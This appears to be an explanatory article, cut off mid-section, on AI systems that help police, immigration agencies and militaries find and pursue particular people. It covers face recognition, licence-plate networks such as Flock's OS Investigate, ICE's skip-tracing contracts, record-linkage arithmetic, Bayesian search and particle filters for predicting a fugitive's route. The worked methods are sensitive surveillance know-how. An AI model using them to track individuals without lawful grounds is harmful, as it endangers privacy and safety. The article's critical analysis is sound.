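# AI systems for locating and pursuing people in policing and war

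## What does it mean to use AI to pursue a person?

Police forces, immigration agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and then track particular people. The software ranges from face recognition on street cameras to programs that sift intercepted phone traffic. A pursuit may end in an arrest or an air strike.

On 16 May 2025, face-recognition cameras in New Orleans identified two of ten escaped prisoners. The camera operator said this happened less than ten minutes after state police passed on their details, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025). Police arrested one of the two soon afterwards and the other days later, Clare Duffy reported for CNN.

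On 28 February 2026, Israeli jets killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in his Tehran compound. The strike came at the start of a campaign in which a classified AI platform searches hacked data for clues to Iranian leaders' whereabouts, according to anonymous officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). It is unknown how much the platform contributed to that strike. The CIA also had a human source, according to *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

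A pursuit system is software or a robot that identifies a particular person, locates them, predicts their movements or follows them. The person sought is called the wanted person in policing and the target in military operations.

### The four tasks

Identifying someone means linking a face, number plate, phone or record to a name, or at least to an entry on a list. Face-recognition software compares a face in an image with a pool of known faces. The Policing Project's *How Policing Agencies Use AI* lists irises, palms, voices, ears and gait as alternatives, and calls accuracy a serious issue for gait. The system outputs a match, which is a claim that the face or plate belongs to the person sought. If it belongs to someone else, the result is a false match. Amir (2026), in *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images*, reported that Interpol had matched 126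 suspected terrorist fighters from 108,076 faces in propaganda, a kind of match that supplies a name but not an address.

Locating a person requires a fix, an estimate of where they are at a given time. The New Orleans system combined identification with location, sending officers alerts with the name and current location of a possible match, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. If the match is wrong, the coordinates may be exact but belong to a stranger. Number plates add more uncertainty because they identify a car, not its driver. Even an accurate fix doesn't guarantee an arrest, whatever tools produced it. An operation that Interpol announced in December 2026 led to 21 arrests and the location of another 24 suspects, according to *INTERPOL hunt nets 21 fugitives* (2026), though Interpol's director of missing and wanted persons spoke of biometrics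 and shared intelligence rather than AI.

Prediction means estimating where the person will be next. The Irish Times reports that Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years, and that one of them showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked. Algorithms added each guard's address, hours of duty, route to work and the official they usually protected to a dossier, building what intelligence officers call a "pattern of life". The guards' routines revealed the movements of the officials they protected.

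Following means keeping up with someone who moves. Software can search for the same figure across several cameras by its appearance, speed and direction, producing a track, which is a series of positions attributed to one person. Each new camera requires a new judgement that the figure is the same person, so a track may begin with the right person and end with the wrong one. A track can also be good enough to steer a weapon. A former Israeli officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the strike that killed the Iranian commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh in June 2025 changed course as he walked from an office to a nearby apartment.

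### The military sequence and the police one

American officers described this work as a sequence well before today's software existed. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the early twenty-first century it would be possible to find, fix, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" came later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* applies the six steps to dynamic targeting, which means action against targets not scheduled in the day's orders. Airmen call the sequence the "kill chain", though it also covers non-lethal action such as information operations.

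Police pursuing a fugitive follow a looser order than the military does: a warrant or a suspicion, a search, a location, and an arrest. The police and military steps correspond roughly as follows.

| Military step | What it involves | Nearest police step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sequence | Commanders set priorities among targets | Warrant or suspicion |
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | Search |
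| Fix | Staff confirm its identity and a position precise enough for an attack | Location |
| Track | Sensors keep continuous contact | Surveillance, if officers cannot move at once |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval | Planning the arrest |
| Engage | The order reaches the weapon's operator, who attacks | Arrest |
| Assess | Staff judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it | Identity check in custody, then court |

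The military steps can overlap or repeat. If sensors lose track of a target, staff must fix it again and may have to find it again first. An armed drone that detects a target on its own may find and fix it almost at once, and the approval that follows may also be quick. Staff can also work backwards, using recorded data to trace a target to where it started, a method the U.S. Air Force describes as especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Air Force doctrine, "fix" covers identity as well as position. Using the word only for a place and time helps separate the question of where a person is from whether he is the right person.

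A case from Agra in India follows the police order closely. Police had sought a man since a robbery in 2002. They processed an old photograph of him with AI, searched social media for possible matches and eventually arrested him, according to The Hitavada's *AI helps cops arrest loot accused after 25 years* (2026). Their reason for seeking him predated the software. In the military sequence, commanders set priorities early but approve an attack on a particular target late, after its location has been fixed. The two sequences differ more in how they end. Officers or a court can release someone arrested by mistake, although the arrest still harms that person, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. Some military hunts end in capture, as Lawfare notes of the US raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

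### Neighbouring uses, and where the line blurs

Police also use software to forecast where and when crime is likely, so they can decide where to send patrols. This is not pursuit, because the software doesn't look for a particular person. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) cites an analysis from Plainfield, New Jersey, that put the success rate of one such product, Geolitica, below 0.5 percent. That is a very poor result for a crime forecast, but it doesn't show whether a camera can recognize a known face.

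Choosing whom to look for is a separate task from finding them. Chicago's police once kept a "Strategic Subjects List" of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in gun violence. The algorithm was used to select these people, not to locate them. A RAND evaluation, which Warren and colleagues summarise, found the people on the list no more likely to become victims of gun violence, and the city dropped the programme.

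That division of labour is now less secure. The American company Flock Safety sells licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable records. WIRED reporters reconstructed a newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, from files exposed through the company's login pages. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people by how they drive* summarises their findings. Fourteen of the tool's ready-made prompts let an officer enter a place, a time and a type of conduct, without a plate, name or physical description, and get a list of drivers or cars whose movements fit. Another prompt starts with everyone arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them. Flock told WIRED that the tool is still in development with a small group of police partners and may change before any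 wider release. The exposed files also didn't include the checks on Flock's servers, so it is uncertain what an officer could actually obtain.

The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, had already objected that an earlier Flock feature generates suspicion, whereas older searches began with a vehicle that police had reason to look for. Project NOLA, the private non-profit behind the New Orleans cameras, does something similar without elaborate software. Some people on its watch lists are wanted by public agencies. Its founder, the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime, as he explained in Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). A person familiar with Israel's military methods told The Irish Times that analysts map who is connected to whom, a technique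 called social network analysis, to identify new targets for surveillance and killing.

It matters whether the same system both selects a person and finds him. When a court issues a warrant and a camera finds the man, there are two possible mistakes, and both can be checked against evidence from outside the system. If he is the wrong man, his fingerprints will differ from those on file. If the warrant was unjustified, a judge can withdraw it. But if the software also supplied the name, finding him proves only that it can find the people it selects. Every match may be correct even if the software had no good reason to select those people.

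### Four degrees of autonomy

Warren and colleagues cite a five-level scale of autonomy that runs from a user who directs everything to an AI that needs no human intervention. For pursuit, it is more useful to rank systems by the action their output leads to, which gives four degrees.

At the lowest level, the system answers a query. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that local police across the United States have searched Flock's plate-reader network for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. The Agra search is also at this level, as is most skip tracing, the work of finding someone's current address or workplace, even when an AI agent (a language model that plans steps and calls tools) runs a series of queries.

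At the next degree, the system sends an alert when it detects someone on a list, without anyone having to run a search. Project NOLA's lists held about 250 people in late 2025, and on busy days its roughly 200 face-recognition cameras produced hundreds of hits. AI Incident Database's *Project NOLA says NOPD opted out of automatic alerts from its facial recognition cameras* (2025) records that the alerts went directly to phones, although the city's own police had by then opted out of receiving them. One installation can work at both degrees. The Standard's *Hong Kong police to introduce AI facial recognition to Smart View surveillance network* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's police planned to add face recognition to their camera network in November 2026, with a search mode for suspects and a real-time alert mode meant mainly for missing people. Alerts for missing people and for fugitives use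 nearly the same technology.

At the third degree the system directs people or machines, for instance by sending patrol cars to where it expects a suspect to stop. The evidence for this degree is much thinner. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes a police major who says, in an endorsement on Flock's own website, that officers followed vehicles across a city through the company's platform and had teams in place before the suspects got out. This is a customer's statement in an advertisement, and it does not establish whether the software or a dispatcher placed the teams. The account of Hajizadeh's death also leaves out who or what redirected the missiles.

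At the fourth degree, the system acts on its own. Examples would be a drone that recognised a face and followed the person without a pilot's command, or a weapon that attacked based on its own match. Nothing in the public accounts of the New Orleans arrests or the Tehran strike shows a system doing this. Police use of queries and alerts is documented, but the evidence for direction in these cases comes from a vendor's publicity.

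Software that answers queries or raises alerts is a form of decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. According to The Irish Times, Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm, independently and with high certainty, that a target is at the place to be attacked and who is with them. But Warren and colleagues give a high-risk rating to tools that score individuals, because their nominally advisory output often shapes what officials do. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson fears a further step he calls "agentic policing", in which an AI model names the most likely suspect from all the data police hold and investigators work backwards to see whether it was right. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, which quotes him, treats this as a possible future, though OS Investigate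 suggests that parts of it are already being tested.

### What is in dispute

Critics and users of these systems disagree about three things: reliability, responsibility and limits on use.

Reliability is hard to judge from outside, even after the event. In early March 2026 Israel bombed a building in Qom where it had said dozens of clerics were expected to discuss Khamenei's successor. The clerics had met online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official then told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the purpose had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill its members. The strike may have been an intelligence failure, depending on whether that account is true. Flock builds warnings about possible mistakes into its search software, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, but a warning does not show how often mistakes occur.

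As more parties share the work, it becomes harder to tell who is responsible. In New Orleans, a non-profit compiled the watch list, shop and bar owners hosted the cameras, and police made the arrests. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" with the legal duties that bind police. Lagarde, who runs the network, replies that it is more accountable than a government one because any host can unplug a camera.

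The debate over limits is about who may use AI to pursue whom, and on what grounds. Chad Marlow, an attorney at the ACLU, told WIRED that tools like Flock's let officers go fishing for crimes. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, argues that Israel has turned targeted killing from an occasional necessity into a strategy. His objection would apply even if every strike hit the intended person.

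## How do police and immigration agencies find a wanted person?

Investigators usually start with a name and need an address where officers can find the person. They collect traces of the person, decide which records are about that person, rank the places those records point to, and check the most likely ones. Software can speed up the first three steps, but someone still has to visit the places to check them.

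In an invented example, police in a city of 200,000 adults have a robbery warrant for Martin Cole, aged 34. They know his full date of birth, an address from two years ago and the plate of a grey Honda registered in his name.

### Collecting the traces

Police can start with the Honda's licence plate. They can put it on a list, so that the next plate reader the car passes sends an alert, or they can search past readings. Flock, which makes these readers, has equipment in more than 6,000 American communities, according to The Next Web, and TechRadar puts the number of its readers and cameras at about 120,000.

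One town's cameras would lose Cole at the town boundary, but Flock stores its customers' readings on its own servers and allows nationwide searches. The ACLU objects that this gives even the smallest town's police chief a powerful means of following drivers. According to the ACLU's critical account of the network, Flock also advertises a "convoy search" for vehicles that often appear together, a search for vehicles seen at several places, and alerts when a suspect vehicle turns up in more than one state. Searches reach back only as far as the police keep the data, and in August 2026 Flock announced a default retention period of seven days. In the invented case, a week's readings show the Honda nine times, mostly around six in the morning beside a warehouse district.

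Police can also search camera footage for a person by appearance. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found in search records that police had used Flock's free-text search at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars. The queries included "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and some mentioned race. A description like that is only useful for a few hours in a small area, since thousands of people may fit it and the person can change clothes. Faces change more slowly, but a face-recognition search returns candidates who look alike, and some of them will not be the wanted person.

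An old arrest report gives Cole's phone number and lists his sister as an emergency contact. The phone company can estimate where the handset is from the masts it connects to, though police may need a court's permission to ask. Government agencies also regularly buy from commercial data brokers, which sell address histories pieced together from sources such as credit applications and property records. In June 2026 ICE signed a $10 million contract with a broker for data on the tax numbers that undocumented immigrants use to file returns. The contract's stated purpose is fraud investigations, and exactly what the data include is unclear, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026).

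Many departments now view such traces on one screen. The police-equipment company Axon sells Fusus, software that combines plate readings with street cameras, body cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors and the cameras of businesses that agree to share them. According to Axon's figures in NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), just over 100 agencies had Fusus in 2024, and the number has more than doubled since. Benjamin Weir, a police captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could do the same work more slowly by opening 40 systems.

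### Linking the records

A pile of traces is of little use until someone decides which of them concern the same man. Statisticians call this record linkage. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and the idea behind it is simple. For each field that two records share, such as a surname, one estimates two probabilities:

- *m*, the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person. This is a little below 1, because clerks make typing errors and people move or marry.
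- *u*, the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. This is high for a common surname and low for a rare one.

The ratio *m/u* measures how much an agreement should raise the odds that the records belong together. If the fields are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds after comparison = odds before × (*m₁/u₁*) × (*m₂/u₂*) × …

Suppose a broker's file has one record for each of the city's 200,000 adults. One record shows a Martin Cole, aged 34, at a flat in Oak Street, updated five weeks ago. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is the wanted man's are about 1 to 200,000. Suppose also that full names agree in 95 percent of pairs of records for the same person and in one in 10,000 pairs for different people, a ratio of 9,500. Birth years agree in 95 percent of same-person pairs and one in 60 different-person pairs, a ratio of 57. If the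 name and birth year both match, multiplying the initial odds by the two ratios gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. That is a 73 percent probability that the record is the wanted man's, and a more than one in four chance that the Oak Street tenant is somebody else.

The broker's record doesn't include the day or month of birth. If it did, and both matched, the odds that the record belonged to the wanted person would rise to more than 900 to 1. An analyst in a hurry who sees the right name and age on a recent record feels much more than 73 percent sure of the match.

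Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the fields are independent, which fails for families. A father and son share a surname, often an address and sometimes a first name, so a program that counts each agreement as fresh evidence will overestimate the probability that their records belong to one man. Raising the threshold for accepting a link reduces these false links, but the program then misses true links where a clerk misspelled a name. No threshold eliminates both errors, though better data can reduce them.

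### Ranking the places and checking them

The records now suggest three places. A simple ranking favours recent evidence and places that several sources mention, which gives the following order.

| Rank | Place | Evidence | Who is really there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oak Street flat | Three commercial databases, the latest entry five weeks old | A different Martin Cole |
| 2 | Warehouse district | Nine plate readings in a week | A warehouse worker who bought the Honda in spring |
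| 3 | Sister's house | Emergency contact in an old arrest report | The wanted man |

The top two results are wrong for different reasons. Oak Street is a false link. It looks well supported because three databases list it, but two of them bought the entry from the first, so the police have only one source. The warehouse district result comes from a fault in the trace. The cameras read the plate correctly every time, but the vehicle register still lists the old owner.

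Whether officers catch this mistake depends on what they check. If they watch Oak Street, they will see a man of about 34 go in and out past a letterbox marked "Cole". This matches the broker's record, which accurately describes the wrong man. To find the mistake, they need information that did not come from the record, such as fingerprints from the earlier arrest, footage of the robbery, or the full date of birth on his driving licence, which would take a minute to ask for.

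### What an AI agent adds

An officer can run all these searches by hand. With an AI agent, he can type a request such as "find where Martin Cole has been staying since June", and the language model works out the steps. It might look up the vehicles registered to Cole, request their plate readings, search for addresses near the places where a car stops, compare these with the homes of relatives, and produce a ranked list of addresses. Each result determines the next search. The agent saves the officer the work of choosing the searches and combining their results, and it doesn't need any data that the police didn't already have.

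That work also gave the officer a chance to notice problems, such as a missing birth date in the broker's file, that a finished summary reading "Oak Street, high confidence" may leave out. Mistakes also carry forward. Once an agent has accepted the wrong Martin Cole, it will look up that man's relatives and car, and the results will be consistent with one another. Even without that effect, five successive links that are each right 95 percent of the time will all be right in only 77 percent of cases.

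Flock has moved towards such a tool in stages. In a press release, Flock Safety announced Nova, a platform that combined plate readings with dispatch logs, police records and open sources. In August 2025 the company added searches in ordinary language, which can find a few dozen relevant images within seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). OS Investigate, first called Nightshift, goes further than either. In August 2026 WIRED's reporters and a security researcher known as Buchodi built a mock-up of its interface from the exposed code, without access to the working system.

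The code contained 69 ready-made prompts, which officers can edit before sending, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Some start with a known plate, as the search for Cole did. The Next Web reports that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined look for patterns. One flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which would match ordinary shoppers as well as shoplifters. OS Investigate can also search an area drawn on a map for a person who fits a physical description, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*.

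Another prompt lists the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood at a certain time of day over, say, the last 14 days, to help find possible witnesses. The officer does not have to name a crime. These vehicles belong mainly to people who live or work there, who may or may not have seen anything. The software filters out buses, articulated lorries, business vans and trailers, leaving largely private cars. In a department that kept Flock's new seven-day default, a 14-day search would cover only half the period unless the tool drew on data stored for longer.

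Starting from a plate, OS Investigate can find names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts, using arrest records, case files, emergency-call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Flock states on its website that its plate readers do not identify who is inside a vehicle. That may be true of the cameras, but it does little to protect a driver's identity if another program then supplies the name. A pattern search starts with movements and looks for the person who made them, the reverse of what police did in the Cole case.

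The code included neither the server checks nor the model's underlying instructions, so WIRED could not establish how the model chooses its searches, how it ranks the results or which requests it would refuse. Officers enter the reason for a search in a box, apparently with no minimum length or required detail, though a server might still reject an inadequate reason. WIRED also could not tell from a mock-up how often the leads are right. Buchodi told WIRED that the tool might be quite useful to investigators and that many innocent activities could trigger it, and both seem likely.

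Flock did not dispute the features. Its spokesman Paris Lewbel described OS Investigate as separate from the plate readers and designed to help investigators work across information that their agencies can already reach. His reply is fair about access, but OS Investigate also removes a limit on time. Without it, an officer could in principle compare 20,000 cars with 20,000 arrest records but would never have the time. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, made the same point to NPR about police data platforms in general. She argued that following someone used to take staff and hours, and that this "organic friction" restrained the police even where the law did not.

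### ICE's skip tracing

ICE has contracted out the search for addresses on a very large scale. In autumn 2025 it asked companies how they would find people and what they would charge. ICE's request, *Skip Tracing / Process Serving*, lays out nearly the same stages as the search for Cole. The contractor receives a file on each person, with a last known address. It searches public records, social media and commercial databases by "automated and manual" means for the person's home or, failing that, workplace, and sends ICE photographs and documents that support the address. Under the draft terms, the contractor has 90 days to report and "may" visit the address to be more certain, but a visit is not always required.

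The programme's planned size grew before work began. The first request was for batches of 10,000 people, with prices for up to a million. The formal call for bids in November put the total at about 1.5 million cases (HigherGov, *Skip Tracing Services*, 2025). The Intercept (2026) reported that one of the companies that won work was Constellis, a military contractor that traces its roots to the mercenary firm Blackwater.

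Each company was to receive about 50,000 last known addresses a month, according to the call for bids, though some accounts don't specify whether that figure is for each company or the whole programme. HigherGov lists the same caseload in the contract of one company, Fraud Inc, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets* (2026) also reports up to 50,000 per company. The size of the list supports this reading too. At 50,000 a month in total, two years of work would cover 1.2 million cases and leave 300,000 untouched when the ordering period ended in December 2027. Fourteen companies with full caseloads would get through 700,000 a month and finish the list in a little over two months.

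Judging by ICE's orders, they have worked far below that rate. ICE had ordered $19.0 million of work by early February 2026, according to HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services*. In August it placed new orders worth $57.1 million with 14 companies, each about three times the size of the company's first order. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents* (2025) takes these details from Project Salt Box, a site that follows ICE's contracts. The two rounds total about $76 million. The contracts' ceilings, the most that ICE may spend, are far higher. Project Salt Box lists twelve contracts with ceilings from $2.6 million to $365.8 million, which add up to $1.11 billion. Newspaper headlines about "bounty hunters" tend to quote the ceilings as if ICE had already spent the money.

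By mid-2026 ICE had ordered $767,500 of work from Constellation Inc. under a contract with a ceiling of $57.8 million, according to Federal Compass' *Skip Tracing Services Nationwide for ICE*. If that sum covered one full month's caseload, ICE paid about $15 a name, which would not buy many visits. The same money could have paid for more visits only if it covered fewer names.

The bonuses are the part of the programme most likely to affect accuracy. In its first request, ICE proposed extra pay for confirming an address on the first attempt, reporting within 48 hours and completing at least 90 percent of a caseload. It also proposed rewards for clear photographs, few errors and compliance with the law. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a WIRED report, the final terms combined a fixed price per case with bonuses for speed and accuracy. The Marshall Project (2026),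 citing The Washington Post, reports that ICE officials told contractors they wanted cases completed "as quickly as possible".

ICE can easily calculate a speed bonus, but to calculate an accuracy bonus it has to know which addresses were wrong. A clear, time-stamped photograph of the flat in Oak Street would have looked like good work. The first request also defined "verify" so loosely that an inconclusive visit counted, although the proposed bonus was for a *successful* verification. An arrest at the address would show that it was right, but if officers find nobody, ICE cannot easily tell a wrong address from a right one whose tenant was out or had just moved.

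The commercial and open-source data that contractors use can be out of date or wrong, according to Biometric Update. ICE first planned to give contractors access to government case systems, but it deleted the clause allowing this in November 2025, and they now work from exported files. This keeps hundreds of private employees out of sensitive databases, but a contractor may keep looking for someone whose case has changed since the export unless ICE sends an update. In January 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, introduced a bill to bar the Department of Homeland Security from giving such work to private firms.

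Some of the companies say they will use AI. AI Solutions 87, whose contract has a ceiling of $48.5 million, makes the boldest claims. Its website advertises AI agents that bring "rapid acceleration" to finding people and map "their entire network", meaning family and other associates. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* found in procurement records that ICE has paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars for the service. The payments are not evidence of how often the company's AI agents find the right address.

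Under the contracts for so-called "bounty hunter AI," ICE chooses the names, the software searches and joins records, a contractor's employee visits and photographs the house, and ICE officers make the arrest. The software is an analytical tool under human direction, not a machine that goes after people by itself, as the phrase suggests. Biometric Update reaches a similar view from the procurement filings, locating the bounty hunting less in the software than in what contractors, who are paid to find people efficiently, do with its output. The software can still do harm, because the employee who drives to an address seldom knows how weak the evidence for that address was.

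### ICE's own targeting and identification tools

ICE officers also have their own software for choosing whom to look for and where. In April 2025 the agency gave Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long run its case-management system, a contract worth about $30 million for a platform called ImmigrationOS. According to ICE's contract documents, the platform's purposes include selecting people for arrest and tracking those who leave the country voluntarily. Another Palantir tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), does the ranking stage of the Cole case on a map. Its user guide describes a display of possible targets, with a dossier on each and a confidence score for the person's current address. Giving a score is more honest than giving only an address, provided that officers know what the score measures. A score of 90 for Oak Street might mean that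 nine in ten such addresses are correct, or only that the entry is recent.

Mobile Fortify works in the opposite direction, from a person to a name. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the image with government photographs and returns possible identities and immigration records. According to a Department of Homeland Security privacy document, people cannot decline the scan, and the department keeps the resulting photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. In a search for a named person, the app could serve as a final identity check before an arrest, but only if the government photographs are labeled with the right names. Officers can also start a pursuit by scanning someone nobody was looking for.

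Flock's own statements left its role in immigration enforcement unclear for a time. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, conceded in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that some of them had been inaccurate. He wrote that the company had no contract with any Homeland Security agency but had run limited pilots with the border agency and with Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal-investigation branch.

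### Finding people at a checkpoint: London

London's Metropolitan Police can find wanted people without an address. Officers park a van with face-recognition cameras in a busy street and load a watch list prepared for that deployment. The software compares each passing face with the list and alerts officers nearby, who look at the two images and decide whether to stop the person. The force immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match. Its annual report lists 962 arrests from 203 deployments in the year to September 2025, or nearly five per deployment. The method hardly relies on record linkage, because the wanted person is a few metres away when the alert arrives. However, the cameras find only people who happen to walk past, and they must scan everyone who does.

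### What the agencies can show for it

Police argue that these tools save time in urgent cases. Quincy Whitner, a lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, told NPR that Fusus helped his department find a man who had shot an officer and fled, by combining city cameras with plate data. *The tech firm that helped police find the Brown shooting suspect* (Duffy) reports that Providence's police chief, Oscar Perez, credited Flock with helping to locate the suspect in the Brown University shooting. In Lynn, Massachusetts, officers traced a stolen car with a six-year-old inside and recovered the child about 39 minutes later. Police1's *From missing children to homicide suspects* describes a Flock website, opened in November 2026, that collects more than 3,000 such cases. There is no good reason to doubt them, but a collection of solved cases leaves out the searches that found nobody or found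 the wrong person.

The evidence for the national totals is much weaker. Langley has repeatedly claimed that Flock helped to solve more than a million crimes in 2025. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) traced the figure to a survey of about 700 police agencies that use Flock. The figure includes investigative leads, searches during active investigations and other uses of the equipment as well as solved cases. When CBS pressed the company, it said instead that its technology had "supported approximately 1 million investigations and incidents". The survey also produced the figure that Flock assisted in 20 percent of cleared cases in its customers' areas, which relied on percentage estimates from 307 agencies. The police of Costa Mesa, California, cited the 20 percent figure when they recommended renewing the city's contract, and the council voted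 6 to 1 to keep the cameras.

Flock's other numbers do not agree with each other. One company fact sheet gave both "2,000+" crimes solved a day and "2,800+" a week, which is about 400 a day. Lewbel said the figures came from different periods, datasets and methods. Langley told CBS that Flock had "detected" 1,025 missing people and 22,000 stolen cars in July 2026, which he called indisputable. But the first number counted vehicles associated with missing-person records. Detecting such a vehicle produces a lead, but someone other than the missing person may be driving it.

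Even perfect counts would not show how many of the cases police would have solved anyway. Andrew Wheeler, a criminologist who has published research on plate readers, told CBS that Flock's survey used no established method to estimate this, and called the figure of a million a probable "gross over-estimate". To estimate this, a researcher would need to compare similar places or periods with and without the cameras. Langley acknowledged that no peer-reviewed study supports the national claims. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, who favours the technology but has a low opinion of the company's statistics, reads the academic research as showing that plate readers have a real effect, though smaller than Flock claims.

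London's 962 arrests are a firmer number, because an arrest is a definite event. But some of those people would have been caught by other means, and here too there is no comparison to show how many. No independent evaluation exists of ICE's skip tracing or of OS Investigate. For the skip tracing, only the size of the list, the prices and the orders are public. ICE tripled those orders in August 2026 without publishing the one number that would justify the increase, the share of addresses where officers found the person they were looking for.

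## How does a system predict where a fugitive will go next?

Searching for an address makes sense if the wanted person keeps returning to it, but when someone drives away from a robbery, any fix on the car is out of date within a minute. Irene van Droffelaar writes in her doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, *Simulation-optimization for fugitive interception* (2025), that control-room staff have at most a few minutes to decide where to place their patrol cars. Software can list the places where the driver might be, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities when news arrives or fails to arrive, but it cannot tell staff which road he will take.

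### When a camera sees nothing

Suppose a fugitive has left town by one of three roads. Based on what they know about him, the police assign a probability of 0.5 to the first road, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to the third. The first road has a camera that detects 80 percent of the fugitives who pass it. He has had time to reach the camera, but it has not detected him.

Bayesian search uses the lack of reports as evidence of which road the fugitive took. For each road, it multiplies the old probability by the chance of getting no reports if he had gone that way, then divides by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

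| Road | Probability before | Chance of silence if he took it | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1/6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1/2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1/3 |

The products add up to 0.6, which is the divisor. A force with one car to spare should now send it to the second road, although nobody has seen the fugitive there.

If the police wrongly assume that the camera is perfect, the chance that it would miss him on the first road becomes 0, and the probabilities for the three roads become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With two cars they would cover the second and third roads either way, but they would now think they had him trapped, when there is a one in six chance that he has escaped by the first. Later evidence cannot correct the zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. If a motorist then reports the car on the first road, the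 program will still rule that road out.

If a second camera on the first road also reported nothing, the probability that the fugitive went that way would fall to about 4 percent, provided the two cameras fail independently. If heavy rain blocked one camera's view, it probably blocked the other's too, and the second camera's lack of a report adds as little information as the copied database entries for Oak Street. Cameras can also report the fugitive by mistake. If the first camera does so in 5 percent of cases when he took another road, a report from it raises the probability of the first road from 50 percent to 94 percent, which still leaves some reason to watch the others.

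### Particle filters

Three roads fit on the back of an envelope. A real network has tens of thousands of junctions, and the fugitive keeps moving. A particle filter copes with this by following a crowd of imaginary fugitives, which programmers call particles, in four steps:

1. The program scatters the particles according to the starting probabilities. With 1,000 of them, it would put 500 on the first road, 300 on the second and 200 on the third.
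2. It moves each particle according to a motion model, a set of rules about speed and turning with some randomness added.
3. When a report or a silence comes in, it gives each particle a weight, equal to the chance of that evidence if the fugitive were where the particle is.
4. It draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, and goes back to the second step.

When the camera doesn't detect the fugitive, the 500 particles on the first road each get a weight of 0.2 and the others each get a weight of 1. The new draw puts about 167 particles on the first road, 500 on the second and 333 on the third, which is the same answer as before. The share of particles in an area is the estimated probability that the fugitive is there.

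Between reports, the program's particles, each a possible location for the fugitive, spread out. A car at 60 km/h may be 10 km away after ten minutes and 20 km away after twenty, so the area that could contain it quadruples. The program can also lose the fugitive altogether. If he is on a farm track that has no particles, later evidence cannot put one there, so programmers often add a few at random.

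Modeling how the target moves is the harder problem. Particle filters and the older Kalman filter (which in its basic form tracks a single bell-shaped estimate) tend to work well only if the target's motion is known or can be estimated accurately, according to *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (Ye, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023). Physics supplies much of that knowledge for a ship or a missile, but to predict the route of a man in a stolen car, the programmer needs a theory of what frightened or well-prepared people do at junctions.

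### Putting cars in the way

Van Droffelaar's dissertation, which the Dutch police's AI lab funded in full, turns such a theory into advice for a control room. Her program first simulates a large number of escape routes, usually 1,000, from the crime to plausible destinations. It then looks for the positions that let the available police cars intercept as many of those routes as possible. Written as a formula, it maximises

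*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₁₀₀₀

where *z* is 1 for a route if some police car stands on it and can get there before the fugitive, and 0 otherwise.

Nine cars and about 10,000 possible positions allow more than 10³⁰ arrangements, too many to try them all. The program therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random arrangements, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. This finds good arrangements but does not prove that they are the best.

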